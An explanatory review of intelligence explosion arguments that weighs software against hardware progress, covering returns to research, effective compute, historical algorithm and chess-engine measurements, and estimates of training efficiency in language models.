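# Algorithmic progress versus hardware in intelligence explosion arguments: what the evidence shows

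## The intelligence explosion argument and the quantities it depends on

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do the work of AI research and each generation helps build the next one faster, so that years of progress happen in months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good published the idea in 1965. Most recent versions of the argument concern software, because chip factories and data centres take years to build, whereas a company can set an improved AI system to work on research almost at once. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives this difference in speed as one reason for looking at software first. The question is whether progress would keep accelerating or fizzle out if AI systems did the AI research while the stock of chips stayed the same. Researchers use the term "software intelligence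 explosion" for a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress that comes from software, with no additional hardware or human labour.

### The feedback loop and the force against it

Suppose a company has AI systems that can do everything its human researchers do, and runs as many copies as its chips allow. If the copies find a way to run the same system with half the computation, the company can run twice as many copies on the same chips, and this larger workforce can look for the next improvement. If they instead find a way to train models with less computation, the company can use the savings to train a more capable successor, which gives it better researchers rather than more of them. Either way, the company increases its research capacity without adding chips.

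The opposing force is that ideas get harder to find. Researchers take the easy gains first and can't take the same gain twice. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data. Once developers have done this, they have to look elsewhere. Each further gain takes more research than the one before, so the outcome depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding new gains.

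Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a toy calculation. One AI researcher writes one "paper" a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months. The same chips can then run two AI researchers, then four after the next doubling, then eight. The pace of these later doublings depends on how quickly the number of papers needed for each one rises.

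| Papers needed for each new doubling | Papers for the first three doublings | Months for the first three doublings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple each time | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | Progress fizzles |
| Double each time | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth |
| Rise by half each time | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | Progress accelerates |

If each doubling of software efficiency takes exactly twice as much research as the last, and the research workforce has also doubled, the pace stays constant. Researchers summarize this balance with the returns to research, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. In this simple setting, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

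The calculation assumes that AI researchers grow in number but not in intelligence. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, remarks that models of this kind describe an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. He treats them as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on raising their own intelligence. Tadepalli is less comfortable with the simplification, finding it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In his own model, the loop needs both more copies and a wider range of skills. Extra copies alone are held up by the tasks that AI cannot do, while a wider range of skills alone divides a fixed stock of chips among more tasks, leaving fewer chips for each.

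Chan and colleagues list further frictions that have little to do with the supply of ideas. Experiments need compute, models need data, and some research tasks may be hard to automate. A large training run can also take three months or more, regardless of the number of researchers.

### Speed-ups, accelerations and singularities

Replacing thousands of human researchers with a far larger automated workforce would speed up progress even if r were well below 1. The pace would jump, then slow as ideas ran out. This one-off speed-up could still be large. Forethought works through a case in which software first doubles in a month and each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, and software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year.

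A self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger claim. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as AI progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. If A is the efficiency of software and Ȧ is the rate at which it improves, this happens when a 1 per cent rise in A, including all its effects on the research workforce, raises Ȧ by more than 1 per cent. If Ȧ rises by exactly 1 per cent, growth is exponential, and if it rises by less, growth slows.

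This test applies to a single moment, so software can pass it now and fail it later. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others. If the low-level code running on the chips is already at half of its maximum efficiency, AI researchers can at most double its efficiency. After that, progress depends on the parts that AI does not help with.

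A mathematical singularity is more extreme still, because the quantity in the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. This happens in the accelerating row of the table. The doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then 1.125, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take 8 months in total. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to do this. He takes the date to mean that the model must have stopped matching the world before then.

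Economists' models have tended to blur the two stronger outcomes. The usual equation is Ȧ = kAᵖ, where k is a constant. With p equal to 1 it gives exponential growth, and with any p above 1 it gives a singularity, so growth that outpaces every exponential always arrives with an infinity attached. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of equation. Under Ȧ = A log A, for instance, A outgrows every exponential and yet stays finite at every date. (The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had drawn the distinction in 2019, as "Type I" and "Type II" growth explosions; Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reprints the passage.)

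Ord's larger objection is that real feedback loops take time. They run in rounds, in which AI systems design a successor, the company trains it, and the successor starts work. If rounds have a minimum length, such as a week, only finitely many fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so no singularity can follow, however large the gain per round. A singularity would require the rounds to shorten so fast that their lengths add up to a finite total, as ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on do. This seems a good reason not to forecast a singularity. It is a much weaker objection to a self-sustaining acceleration, which could continue through many rounds, and a very large range of capability, before the rounds stopped getting shorter.

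Researchers define "intelligence explosion" differently. Cunningham and colleagues use it only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it to mean years of progress in months or less. Two people can therefore disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible and still expect the same future.

### What "recursive self-improvement" means

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is used even less consistently. In a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham find that people agree only that it refers to feedback from what models can do to how fast models improve. Some people apply it to any such feedback, some only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only to AI development without human involvement.

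Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June 2026, defines recursive self-improvement narrowly, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Favaro and Clark judged that AI had not reached that point. In a newsletter from the same month, which Cunningham quotes, Clark called this the "maximalist" version and also described a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies. Ord uses the term for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes gains that soon fizzle out. The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* distinguishes an "easy" kind, in which AIs replace human researchers and build new AI systems, from a "hard" kind, in which a single system rewrites its own design and keeps its memories and goals.

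Full automation of AI research is neither necessary nor sufficient for progress to accelerate, so calling a process "recursive self-improvement" does little to establish whether it will accelerate. Every row of the table above assumes full automation, but progress fizzles in one of them. In Tadepalli's model, the share of research tasks that only humans can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and progress can still accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term in their technical work for this sort of reason. In the broad sense of AI systems helping to build better AI systems, recursive self-improvement is already under way, and the dispute is over how strong the feedback is.

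### Compute and hardware

Compute is the amount of calculation used for a purpose, and researchers usually count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. AI companies use it in three main ways. Training compute produces the finished model. Experiment compute tests research ideas, largely through training runs whose results never become a product. Inference compute runs existing models, including any automated researchers.

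A company can move chips between these jobs. Training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so when a training run ends, the same chips can run an enormous number of copies. But with a fixed stock of chips, a company can still have too little inference compute to run many automated researchers, too little experiment compute to test their ideas, or too little training compute to turn good ideas into a much better successor. A result about one kind of shortage does not necessarily apply to another. For example, Tadepalli's conditions for an explosion concern only inference compute, and he says they leave open whether a lack of training or experiment compute would prevent one.

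"Hardware" can refer to either hardware progress or compute growth in this debate. Hardware progress is improvement in the computing performance that a chip gives per dollar. Compute growth is the rise in the compute that developers actually use, which comes from both better chips and bigger budgets. If a developer doubles its spending while chips also double in performance per dollar, its compute quadruples, and hardware progress supplies one of the two doublings. If software efficiency triples in the same period, it has grown more than chip performance per dollar but less than compute. A claim that algorithms have improved faster than hardware is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker specifies which quantity they mean.

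The software-only question holds total compute fixed, which rules out bigger budgets as well as better chips. No company would choose to do this, but the assumption isolates the part of the process that could run faster than anyone can build data centres. Forethought acknowledges that chips would in reality keep improving, which would make an explosion more likely. Cunningham and colleagues model an additional loop in which better AI brings in revenue that buys more chips.

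### Software progress and effective compute

Software progress is any change that lets a model reach a given capability with less compute. It includes new model designs, better training methods, cleaner data, and "scaffolding", the code around a model that lets it use tools or work in several steps. Algorithmic progress is the part that comes from model designs and training methods, but many studies use the term for all software progress. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, says he does this too and calls the term "a bit of a misnomer", because better data may account for much of the gain.

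Researchers quantify algorithmic improvements by how much training compute they save. If a model needs 100 units of training compute to reach a certain test score, and a new method reaches the same score with 50, the method has a compute-equivalent gain of 2, the factor by which it reduces the compute required. A developer who still uses all 100 units now gets a model that would have needed 200 units under the old method. Those 200 units are the model's effective compute, defined as actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from software since some reference date. If the developer also triples its actual compute to 300 units, its effective compute is 600.

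The multiplication assumes that the gain is 2 at every size of training run, but the gain may vary with size. A method could save half the compute in a small run and nine tenths of it in a very large one. Epoch AI's Ho calls such innovations "scale-dependent", and their compute-equivalent gain can only be stated for a given size of run. He gives a further exception in distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation can reduce the compute needed to reach a score that the larger model has already reached, but it does not let the same amount of compute reach a higher score, so halving the compute needed in this way is not equivalent to doubling the compute available.

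Effective compute in this sense also concerns training only. The feedback loop runs partly on inference efficiency, which sets how many automated researchers fit on the chips, and Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates of r for AI research measure training efficiency instead. Nobody knows how closely the two track each other. (Tadepalli gives "effective compute" a different meaning again, the amount of research labour that a stock of chips can supply.)

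Measuring "a given capability" also requires a scale. Researchers often use a model's score on one test or its error in predicting text. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task.

### The four premises

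Even if AI systems will be able to do AI research, the argument for a software intelligence explosion depends on four further claims.

1. Software supplies a large share of AI progress. If bigger training runs had produced nearly all of it, a company with a fixed stock of chips would have little left to accelerate.
2. That share is not merely a by-product of growing compute. Developers may have made a few scale-dependent discoveries years ago and collected ever larger gains from them by training ever larger models. Freeze the compute, and those gains stop growing.
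3. Returns to research do not fall too fast. In the simple model r has to stay above 1, and it must drop below that eventually, since software cannot improve without limit.
4. Research labour can stand in for compute. The loop multiplies researchers and leaves the chips for their experiments where they were. Economists describe how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution. If it is high, more thought per experiment makes up for fewer experiments. If it is low, the new researchers mostly wait in a queue.

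The premises are hard to test separately because compute, research staff and software efficiency all grew together in the years that supply the data. Chan and colleagues point out that if growing compute produced some of the gains that researchers have attributed to software, then estimates of r from those years overstate the effect of research effort, and r would be lower once compute stopped growing.

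## Early claims about software and hardware, and the first long-run measurements

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) made the original argument for an intelligence explosion, without separating software from hardware or giving rates of progress. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good expected the machine to be a vast artificial neural network, probably "ultraparallel", meaning that huge numbers of components would work at once, as in a brain. He thought that whoever could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost, and he pictured a machine improving itself by acquiring new equipment.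 To the extent that the gains came from equipment, the explosion could go no faster than the equipment could be built.

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts over whether generally intelligent AI systems could improve themselves very quickly, or "foom". Yudkowsky thought that a single project's system might get far ahead of the rest of the world if it could rewrite its own algorithms. Hanson expected capability to come from many modest innovations spread over many developers, which would make such a large lead unlikely. Much of the disagreement depended on whether software improves through a few large insights or many small ones, and little systematic data on that existed at the time.

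### Why late software would make a takeoff sharper

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, a philosophy conference paper, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg (2010) examined an argument that several AI researchers had made. These researchers argued that chips with more processing power than a human brain would become cheap within a few decades and that the software would follow within about two decades more, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060.

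The step from chips to software is the weak part of the argument. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a 2010 talk summary, Sandberg estimated that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, while AI had improved far less. He suggested that progress in AI depended on rare insights that have to come one after another. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't match a thousand people working for ten, because researchers need the results of one experiment before they can plan the next.

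The takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, also depends on whether hardware or software is the constraint. If hardware is the constraint, researchers build the first human-level AI about as soon as anyone can afford a machine to run it on. The AI takes up most of that machine, which leaves little room for copies, and the explosion can at first go only as fast as hardware grows. If software is the constraint, chips keep improving for years after they are good enough. Suppose that performance per dollar doubles every two years and the software arrives 20 years after the hardware is good enough. The budget that would have run one AI can then run about a thousand from the start. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang" and concluded that anyone pessimistic about software should expect a late and very sharp takeoff. Anna Salamon (2011), of the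 Singularity Institute, argued that if software is the bottleneck, there may also be enough hardware to run the first human-level AIs much faster than human thought.

If extra researchers can't speed up a sequence of insights, a thousand copies of an AI researcher shouldn't be able to speed it up much either, which is a problem for the argument. Running the copies faster partly solves this, because a faster mind gets through the sequence sooner, but it still has to wait for its experiments. Trammell (2026) returns to the problem in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Two research teams can duplicate each other's work, and the second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing.

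Neural networks also weaken the contrast between the two cases. The chips that trained the first human-level network could run a great many copies of it, even if the software arrived no later than the hardware. Sandberg had assumed that a project limited by hardware would have little computing power to spare for copies.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, listed the record of chess programs among the evidence people had cited, alongside human evolution and Moore's law, the long-run doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Such evidence is ambiguous. Chess programs gained rating points at a steady pace while their computers became exponentially faster, which could mean dependable progress or poor returns on hardware. Yudkowsky asked for measurements, and proposed that each side write down a return-on-investment curve so that it could state which theories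 it thought the historical record had refuted. *New report*, the post that announced the paper, gives an example of evidence that is easy to misread. Yudkowsky suggested that hominid brains grew because better wiring raised the benefit of each increase in size, so their growth is not direct evidence of what size alone can do. Computing has the same difficulty, because better algorithms can make extra hardware more valuable.

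### Grace's six domains

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published Yudkowsky's paper and, in the same year, a first collection of data, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013). Grace wanted to know how fast algorithms improve and whether they improve smoothly. She reasoned that if algorithms reliably took between half a year and five years to become twice as good, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. She added that AI researchers might well be more productive than the people who made the past improvements.

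Where someone had run successive versions of a program on the same computer, she attributed any gain to software. Elsewhere, she subtracted an estimate of the contribution of faster hardware from the overall improvement.

| Field | Progress | Part due to software |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true) | 5–15% a year in competitions, 2007–2011 | All, as hardware was fixed |
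| Chess | About 50 rating points a year over four decades | About half |
| Go | About one stone of handicap a year over three decades | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | About 5.5 digits a year over two decades | Unclear, as the compute used rose 10,000-fold |
| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
| Mixed integer programming (optimization in which some quantities must be whole numbers) | Speed roughly doubled each year | All, as hardware was fixed |
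| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy | Not separated |

Grace concluded that gains from algorithms had been 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware. She described the report as a collection of first glances, and some of the estimates are rough. In chess, her sources' estimates of the gain from doubling a processor's speed ranged from almost nothing to 60 rating points. The largest jump in one well-known rating list came in 2008, when the organizers moved to much faster computers and added a much stronger program at about the same time. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* puts that jump at four years of ordinary progress, in a record otherwise regular from 1984 to 2018.

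Grace also acknowledged selection bias. People publicize fields that are improving quickly, and the physics figures came from a report written to argue for funding simulations. For this reason, she trusted competitions more than retrospective surveys. In her data, satisfiability solvers improved by 5 to 15 per cent a year in competitions and by far more on problems that an expert had picked afterwards to illustrate progress.

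Progress also depended on how hard the problem was. Types of randomly generated satisfiability problem that had taken more than 100 seconds to solve took, on average, about an eighth as long two years later, while types that had taken less than a second took longer. These times are for the easier instances of each type.

### Dividing a gain between software and hardware

The most quoted comparison of the period appears in a White House advisory report, which *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* (Hanson, 2013) quotes. According to the report, solving a production-planning problem became 43 million times faster over 15 years. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

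Because the two factors multiply, it makes more sense to compare them by counting doublings than by taking their ratio, which is 43. Hardware doubled the speed about 10 times and algorithms about 15 times, so algorithms account for three fifths of the total. Grace thought that the speaker who presented the figures had very likely chosen the problem to show a large speed-up. She also cites figures from Robert Bixby, a developer of optimization software, for another class of linear programming problems. There, algorithms gave a factor of 3,300 and hardware 1,600, which is close to an even split in doublings. The algorithms then improved little between 2004 and 2011.

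Bixby reported on the broadest solver test, which ran versions of the commercial solver CPLEX released between 1991 and 2007 on 1,852 mixed integer problems from real applications, apparently all on the same hardware. The result therefore doesn't depend on the choice of a single problem, and it is the main basis for the yearly doubling in the table. However, the test measures how old software performs on modern problems, and the old versions were written for the smaller problems and computers of their time.

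Counting doublings works as long as the problem stays the same size. In practice, people with faster computers take on larger problems, and then there is no single way to divide the gain between hardware and software. Suppose an old algorithm needs n² steps to process n items, while a new one needs n × log₂ n, where log₂ n is the number of times n can be halved before it reaches 1. The old computer can carry out a million steps in the time available, and the new one a billion. The largest problem each combination of algorithm and computer can solve in that time is as follows:

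| | Old algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Old computer | 1,000 items | 63,000 items |
| New computer | 32,000 items | 40 million items |

Together the two improvements make the largest feasible problem 40,000 times bigger. If the computer came first, hardware accounts for a factor of 32 and software for 1,250. If the algorithm came first, software accounts for 63 and hardware for 630. Each improvement has a larger effect when the other is already in place, and any rule for dividing the joint effect between them is a convention. A statement such as "half of progress came from software" therefore needs to specify the problem size, the scale of measurement and the order of comparison.

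### Algorithm families and problem size

The White House report had claimed that gains from algorithms vastly exceeded gains from processors in many areas, but its only evidence came from linear solvers. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, measured progress across algorithms in general. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to assemble 113 families of algorithms, each containing all the algorithms for one problem. They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it reduced how fast the worst-case number of steps grows with the size of the problem. They measured hardware progress using a standard benchmark of processor speed from 1978 to 2017.

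| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median algorithm family improves more than hardware only once inputs reach about a trillion items. Input size matters because algorithms whose running time grows more slowly give larger speed-ups on larger inputs. For nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, the same discoveries give a 15-fold speed-up on a hundred items and about a 4-million-fold speed-up on a hundred million.

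The variation between families is larger still. Nearly half improved little or not at all, even on large problems, while 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, mostly because researchers replaced exponential-time methods with ones whose running time grows much more slowly with problem size. With this much variation, the average of a few well-known cases is a poor guide to algorithms in general.

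Some algorithm families stopped improving because they had reached the best possible growth rate. The maximum subarray problem, for example, asks which consecutive numbers in a list of n numbers have the largest sum. The first method, from 1977, took about n³ steps. Later methods took about n² and then n log n, and a 1982 method took about n. No exact method can have a lower growth rate, because it has to read every number at least once. Across all families, the rate of discovery fell after the 1970s. Sherry and Thompson mention such limits as one possible reason. They also suggest that the easy ideas may have run out or that researchers may have turned to approximate methods.

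Sherry and Thompson found large, infrequent jumps, whereas Grace found fairly smooth curves over a few years. These findings are compatible because they measured different things. A chess program or a commercial solver contains many components, and its developers tune all of them. Sherry and Thompson left out tuning, savings in memory and better use of parallel chips, so their results show only the occasional breakthrough. To check whether the breakthroughs held up in practice, they reconstructed actual step counts for 65 per cent of families and found almost the same improvements. Exceptions include fast methods of matrix multiplication with so much overhead that, as far as they knew, nobody had implemented them.

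### Modern chess engines on old computers

Chess allows a more direct test, because old and new programs can still play each other. Players and programs have Elo ratings, and a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 64 per cent. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) reduced the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a leading conventional engine, could examine until its rating fell to about 2,850. That was the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion whom IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue defeated in 1997. Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 could have played at that level on a 1994 desktop computer.

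A year later, he revised the date in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), using Stockfish's measured speed on old processors instead of general speed ratings. He found that Stockfish would have needed a desktop computer from 1997 to match Kasparov. The desktop programs actually available did not reach that level until about 2006. Better software was therefore worth at most about ten years of hardware progress, a measured example of the overhang Sandberg had described in theory.

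In the same experiment, extra hardware helped Stockfish less when it already had more compute. Halving its compute lowered its rating by 335 points when it could examine 8,500 positions per move, but by only 14 points when it could examine 17 million. Hardware therefore explains much more of the progress in the early decades of computer chess than in the recent ones, even if chips improved at a constant rate throughout.

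Hippke also ran the comparison in the other direction, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good desktop processor became about eight times faster over the same years. Stockfish 3 gained 189 rating points from eight times the compute. Hippke divided this by the rating gap between the two versions, which is 379 points on an independent list and 631 in Stockfish's own tests, and inferred that compute explained 30 to 50 per cent of the progress. But that gap comes from software alone, so the total should also have included the hardware gain, which makes compute's share nearer a quarter to a third. Measured in doublings of compute, hardware supplied three and software the equivalent of five. All the games were very short, so longer ones might give a different result.

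These experiments answered a question from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) looked for evidence from chess on how easy it is to improve software, because that affects the dynamics of a singularity. If new programs were better only on new computers, software progress would be largely a by-product of hardware progress. Stockfish 8 was far better than its predecessors on old computers too, so adaptation to bigger computers can't explain all of the improvement. It probably explains some of it, since the advantage of modern software shrank on the slowest machines. Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on a neural network, also needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a 1990s processor, and the oldest machines might not be able to run its larger networks at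 all.

### Does hardware drive the discovery of algorithms?

Hanson had raised a broader version of this question after seeing a draft of Grace's report. Hardware and algorithms seemed to improve at rates within a factor of two of each other. He found this an odd coincidence, because huge companies with tightly coordinated research make chips, while small groups working on their own problems make most algorithms.

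He considered four possible common causes and found it most plausible that hardware drives algorithms, because researchers always have many ideas for better algorithms but can explore only those their computers can handle. He later added that people may also already know of a better algorithm whose overhead makes it useless until computers become more powerful. He found the other three explanations weaker. Digital technologies might tend to improve quickly, but plenty of them don't. Better programming tools might help both fields, but the usual accounts of either give tools little of the credit. New algorithms might make each generation of chips possible, but this was not what he had heard about the chip industry.

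If Hanson is right, software progress would slow down once compute stopped growing, which would weaken the second of the four premises. Hanson himself wrote that his theory leaves less prospect of huge gains from self-improving algorithms. He suggested testing it by comparing parallel and sequential algorithms. Chips had stopped getting much faster at doing one step after another but were still getting better at doing many steps at once, so parallel algorithms should keep improving while strictly sequential ones slow down.

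Sherry and Thompson's data make the coincidence look weaker. Their algorithm families improved at rates from zero to more than 1,000 per cent a year, with no sign of a common pace close to that of hardware. Grace's fields may have matched hardware partly because they were the ones where people were making steady progress and recording it. Some large gains also needed no computer. In five years, better strategies that a person can work out on paper cut the maximum subarray problem from about n³ steps to about n.

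Modern chess engines win on old hardware, so Hanson's second mechanism, the overhead of running a better program, explains only part of the record. But developers may still have needed modern hardware to find the better program, which is his first mechanism. A reply under Hippke's second post explains that engine developers test each change by playing thousands of fast games. A programmer in 1997 could have run Stockfish 8 but could not have run anything like the number of games that went into making it. The chess evidence therefore doesn't weaken the first mechanism, which in the terms of the software-only argument is a claim about experiment compute.

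Hardware growth could also have helped algorithms improve by attracting people to the field. Sandberg observed that as computing grew, more clever people took computer science degrees and went on to invent things. This would tie algorithms to hardware in the historical data as tightly as Hanson's account does. The difference matters because automated researchers could replace missing people but not missing experiments. Grace's growth rates can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

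### From older fields to machine learning

Algorithmic progress is easier to measure in the older fields because everyone agrees on the task. OpenAI points out in its work on training efficiency that machine learning lacks the clear measure of difficulty that problems such as sorting have. Sorting methods can be compared directly because they all produce a sorted list. Two language models with the same test score may differ in many other ways, so it is harder to establish that one achieves the same performance as the other with less compute.

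Sherry and Thompson suggest that algorithms have been particularly important in machine learning because its datasets are so large. Their data can't confirm this, because they studied only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, which trained neural networks don't. The idea that an algorithm's value depends on scale does apply to machine learning, and later experiments on language models have tested it directly. The ceilings on algorithmic improvement apply less well, because a proof can establish how slowly an exact method's computation can grow with problem size, but no comparable result establishes the minimum compute needed for a model of a given ability.

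Thompson and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. They found that computing power explained 49 to 94 per cent of the improvement, and that linear gains in performance took exponential increases in compute. The philosopher David Thorstad uses this result in his case against the singularity hypothesis. But whether gains count as linear depends on the scale. Every 400 Elo points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so a program that gains points at a steady rate is improving its odds exponentially. Grace had warned in 2013 that progress which slows down on one measure always speeds up on some other. The percentages may also overstate the contribution of compute, because software improved over the same years and a statistical link with compute can include some of software's effect.

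Grace's machine learning data are the least useful part of her report for this purpose. They are mainly accuracy scores in speech recognition, translation and vision, with no estimate of hardware's share, and they stop just as deep learning was taking over. AI Impacts notes that nobody has updated her findings since 2013. Grace also quotes an email from the AI researcher Yann LeCun about the victory that began this change. Geoffrey Hinton's team won a 2012 image recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 per cent, when everyone else had about 25. LeCun attributed the win to a very efficient implementation on graphics chips of a method he had developed long before. It let the team train a model in about a week on one machine and spend eight months trying variations. This account includes both of Hanson's mechanisms, since better hardware made an old algorithm useful and let the team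 search for improvements to it.

None of these studies contains enough data to estimate r, which requires measuring research effort as well as improvement. Grace collected mostly measures of improvement because she found it hard to tell how much work had gone into even a one-person chess program. Later researchers have tried to estimate r for Stockfish, whose development has an unusually full public record.

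## Estimates of training efficiency from published models

Most measurements of software progress in machine learning come from models that developers have already trained. Researchers record each model's release date, its score on some test and the compute used to train it, then estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given result has fallen. Some compare only models with about the same score. Others fit an equation to models of every size and score, which uses more of the data but requires more assumptions. For language models, both methods usually find that the compute needed falls several-fold each year, with very wide margins of error.

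### Tracking the least compute that reaches a fixed score

The first method starts with a score and the earliest model to reach it. The researcher goes through later models in order of release and keeps each one that reached the score with less compute than any before it. They then plot all of these models by date, with compute on a logarithmic scale, and draw a line through them. The slope of the line is the rate of progress.

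Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used this method on image recognition. They trained their own copy of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 contest, and measured how much compute later designs needed to match its accuracy. (The copy had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1 per cent of images.) They trained most of the later designs themselves from open-source code. The most efficient design of 2019, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it took 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half as many operations on each pass. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, while chips improving at the original pace of Moore's law would have become 11 times more efficient over the same seven years.

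The factor of 44 depends on details of the training runs. AlexNet reached 99.6 per cent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. For the later networks, Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for lowering the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes after each batch of images. This often made the networks look two to four times more efficient without meaningfully changing their final accuracy.

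The choice of target score can matter more than either. *Algorithmic progress*, Erdil's summary of his later work on image recognition, reports that the measured pace can vary about tenfold between an easy target and a difficult one.

Ho (2024), in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, describes a related ambiguity. Progress could mean the compute that new methods save when they match an old model, or the extra compute that old methods would need to match a new one. If a scale-dependent method saves half the compute in a small run and 90% in a large one, the gain is twofold for matching an old, small model and tenfold for matching a new, large one. Published models usually provide evidence for only the first number, because nobody did the large run with the old method.

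The fixed-score method measures catch-up progress, in which developers reach an existing capability with less compute. A software intelligence explosion requires frontier progress, in which the best models improve beyond what anyone has achieved, so the method provides limited evidence about such an explosion. Scher (2025) distinguishes the two kinds of progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* and gives reasons why they might differ. Catch-up may be faster because developers can train on the outputs of a stronger model and know that the target is achievable. On the other hand, if extra compute brings little improvement at the frontier, matching a modest gain from better software there may take an enormous amount of compute.

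### Fitting performance to compute and date

The second method uses scaling laws, which are equations fitted to experiments that relate a model's error to its size and training data. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied this method to image recognition. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every 9 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months falls within that interval.

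The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for more than 400 models on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. About 230 of the models, from 2012 to 2023, came with enough information to use. To measure performance they used loss, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next piece of text. Their starting point was a scaling law from 2022:

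L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on infinite data. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is that from finite data. A, B, α and β are constants.

To include software progress, Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods make each parameter and each piece of text exponentially more effective over time. In the equation, N becomes N × eⁿᵗ and D becomes D × eᵈᵗ, where t is the number of years since a reference date and n and d are the two growth rates. Training compute is approximately 6 × N × D, so the two rates add, and the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of eⁿ⁺ᵈ each year.

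The rounded central values are 0.06 for n and 0.9 for d, which imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.6 a year. The headline result is a halving every 8.4 months, or a factor of 2.7 a year, which other researchers usually round to 3. It is the median from refitting the equation to many random resamples of the data. The 95 per cent interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from a factor of 6.4 a year down to 1.8. The separate values of n and d are much less certain, because a fit that raises one tends to lower the other.

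Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation. The ten that best predicted the performance of models left out of the fit gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. As a check, they applied the fixed-score method to the same data. The compute needed to match a 2019 language model halved every 5.9 months for OpenAI's GPT-2 and every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM.

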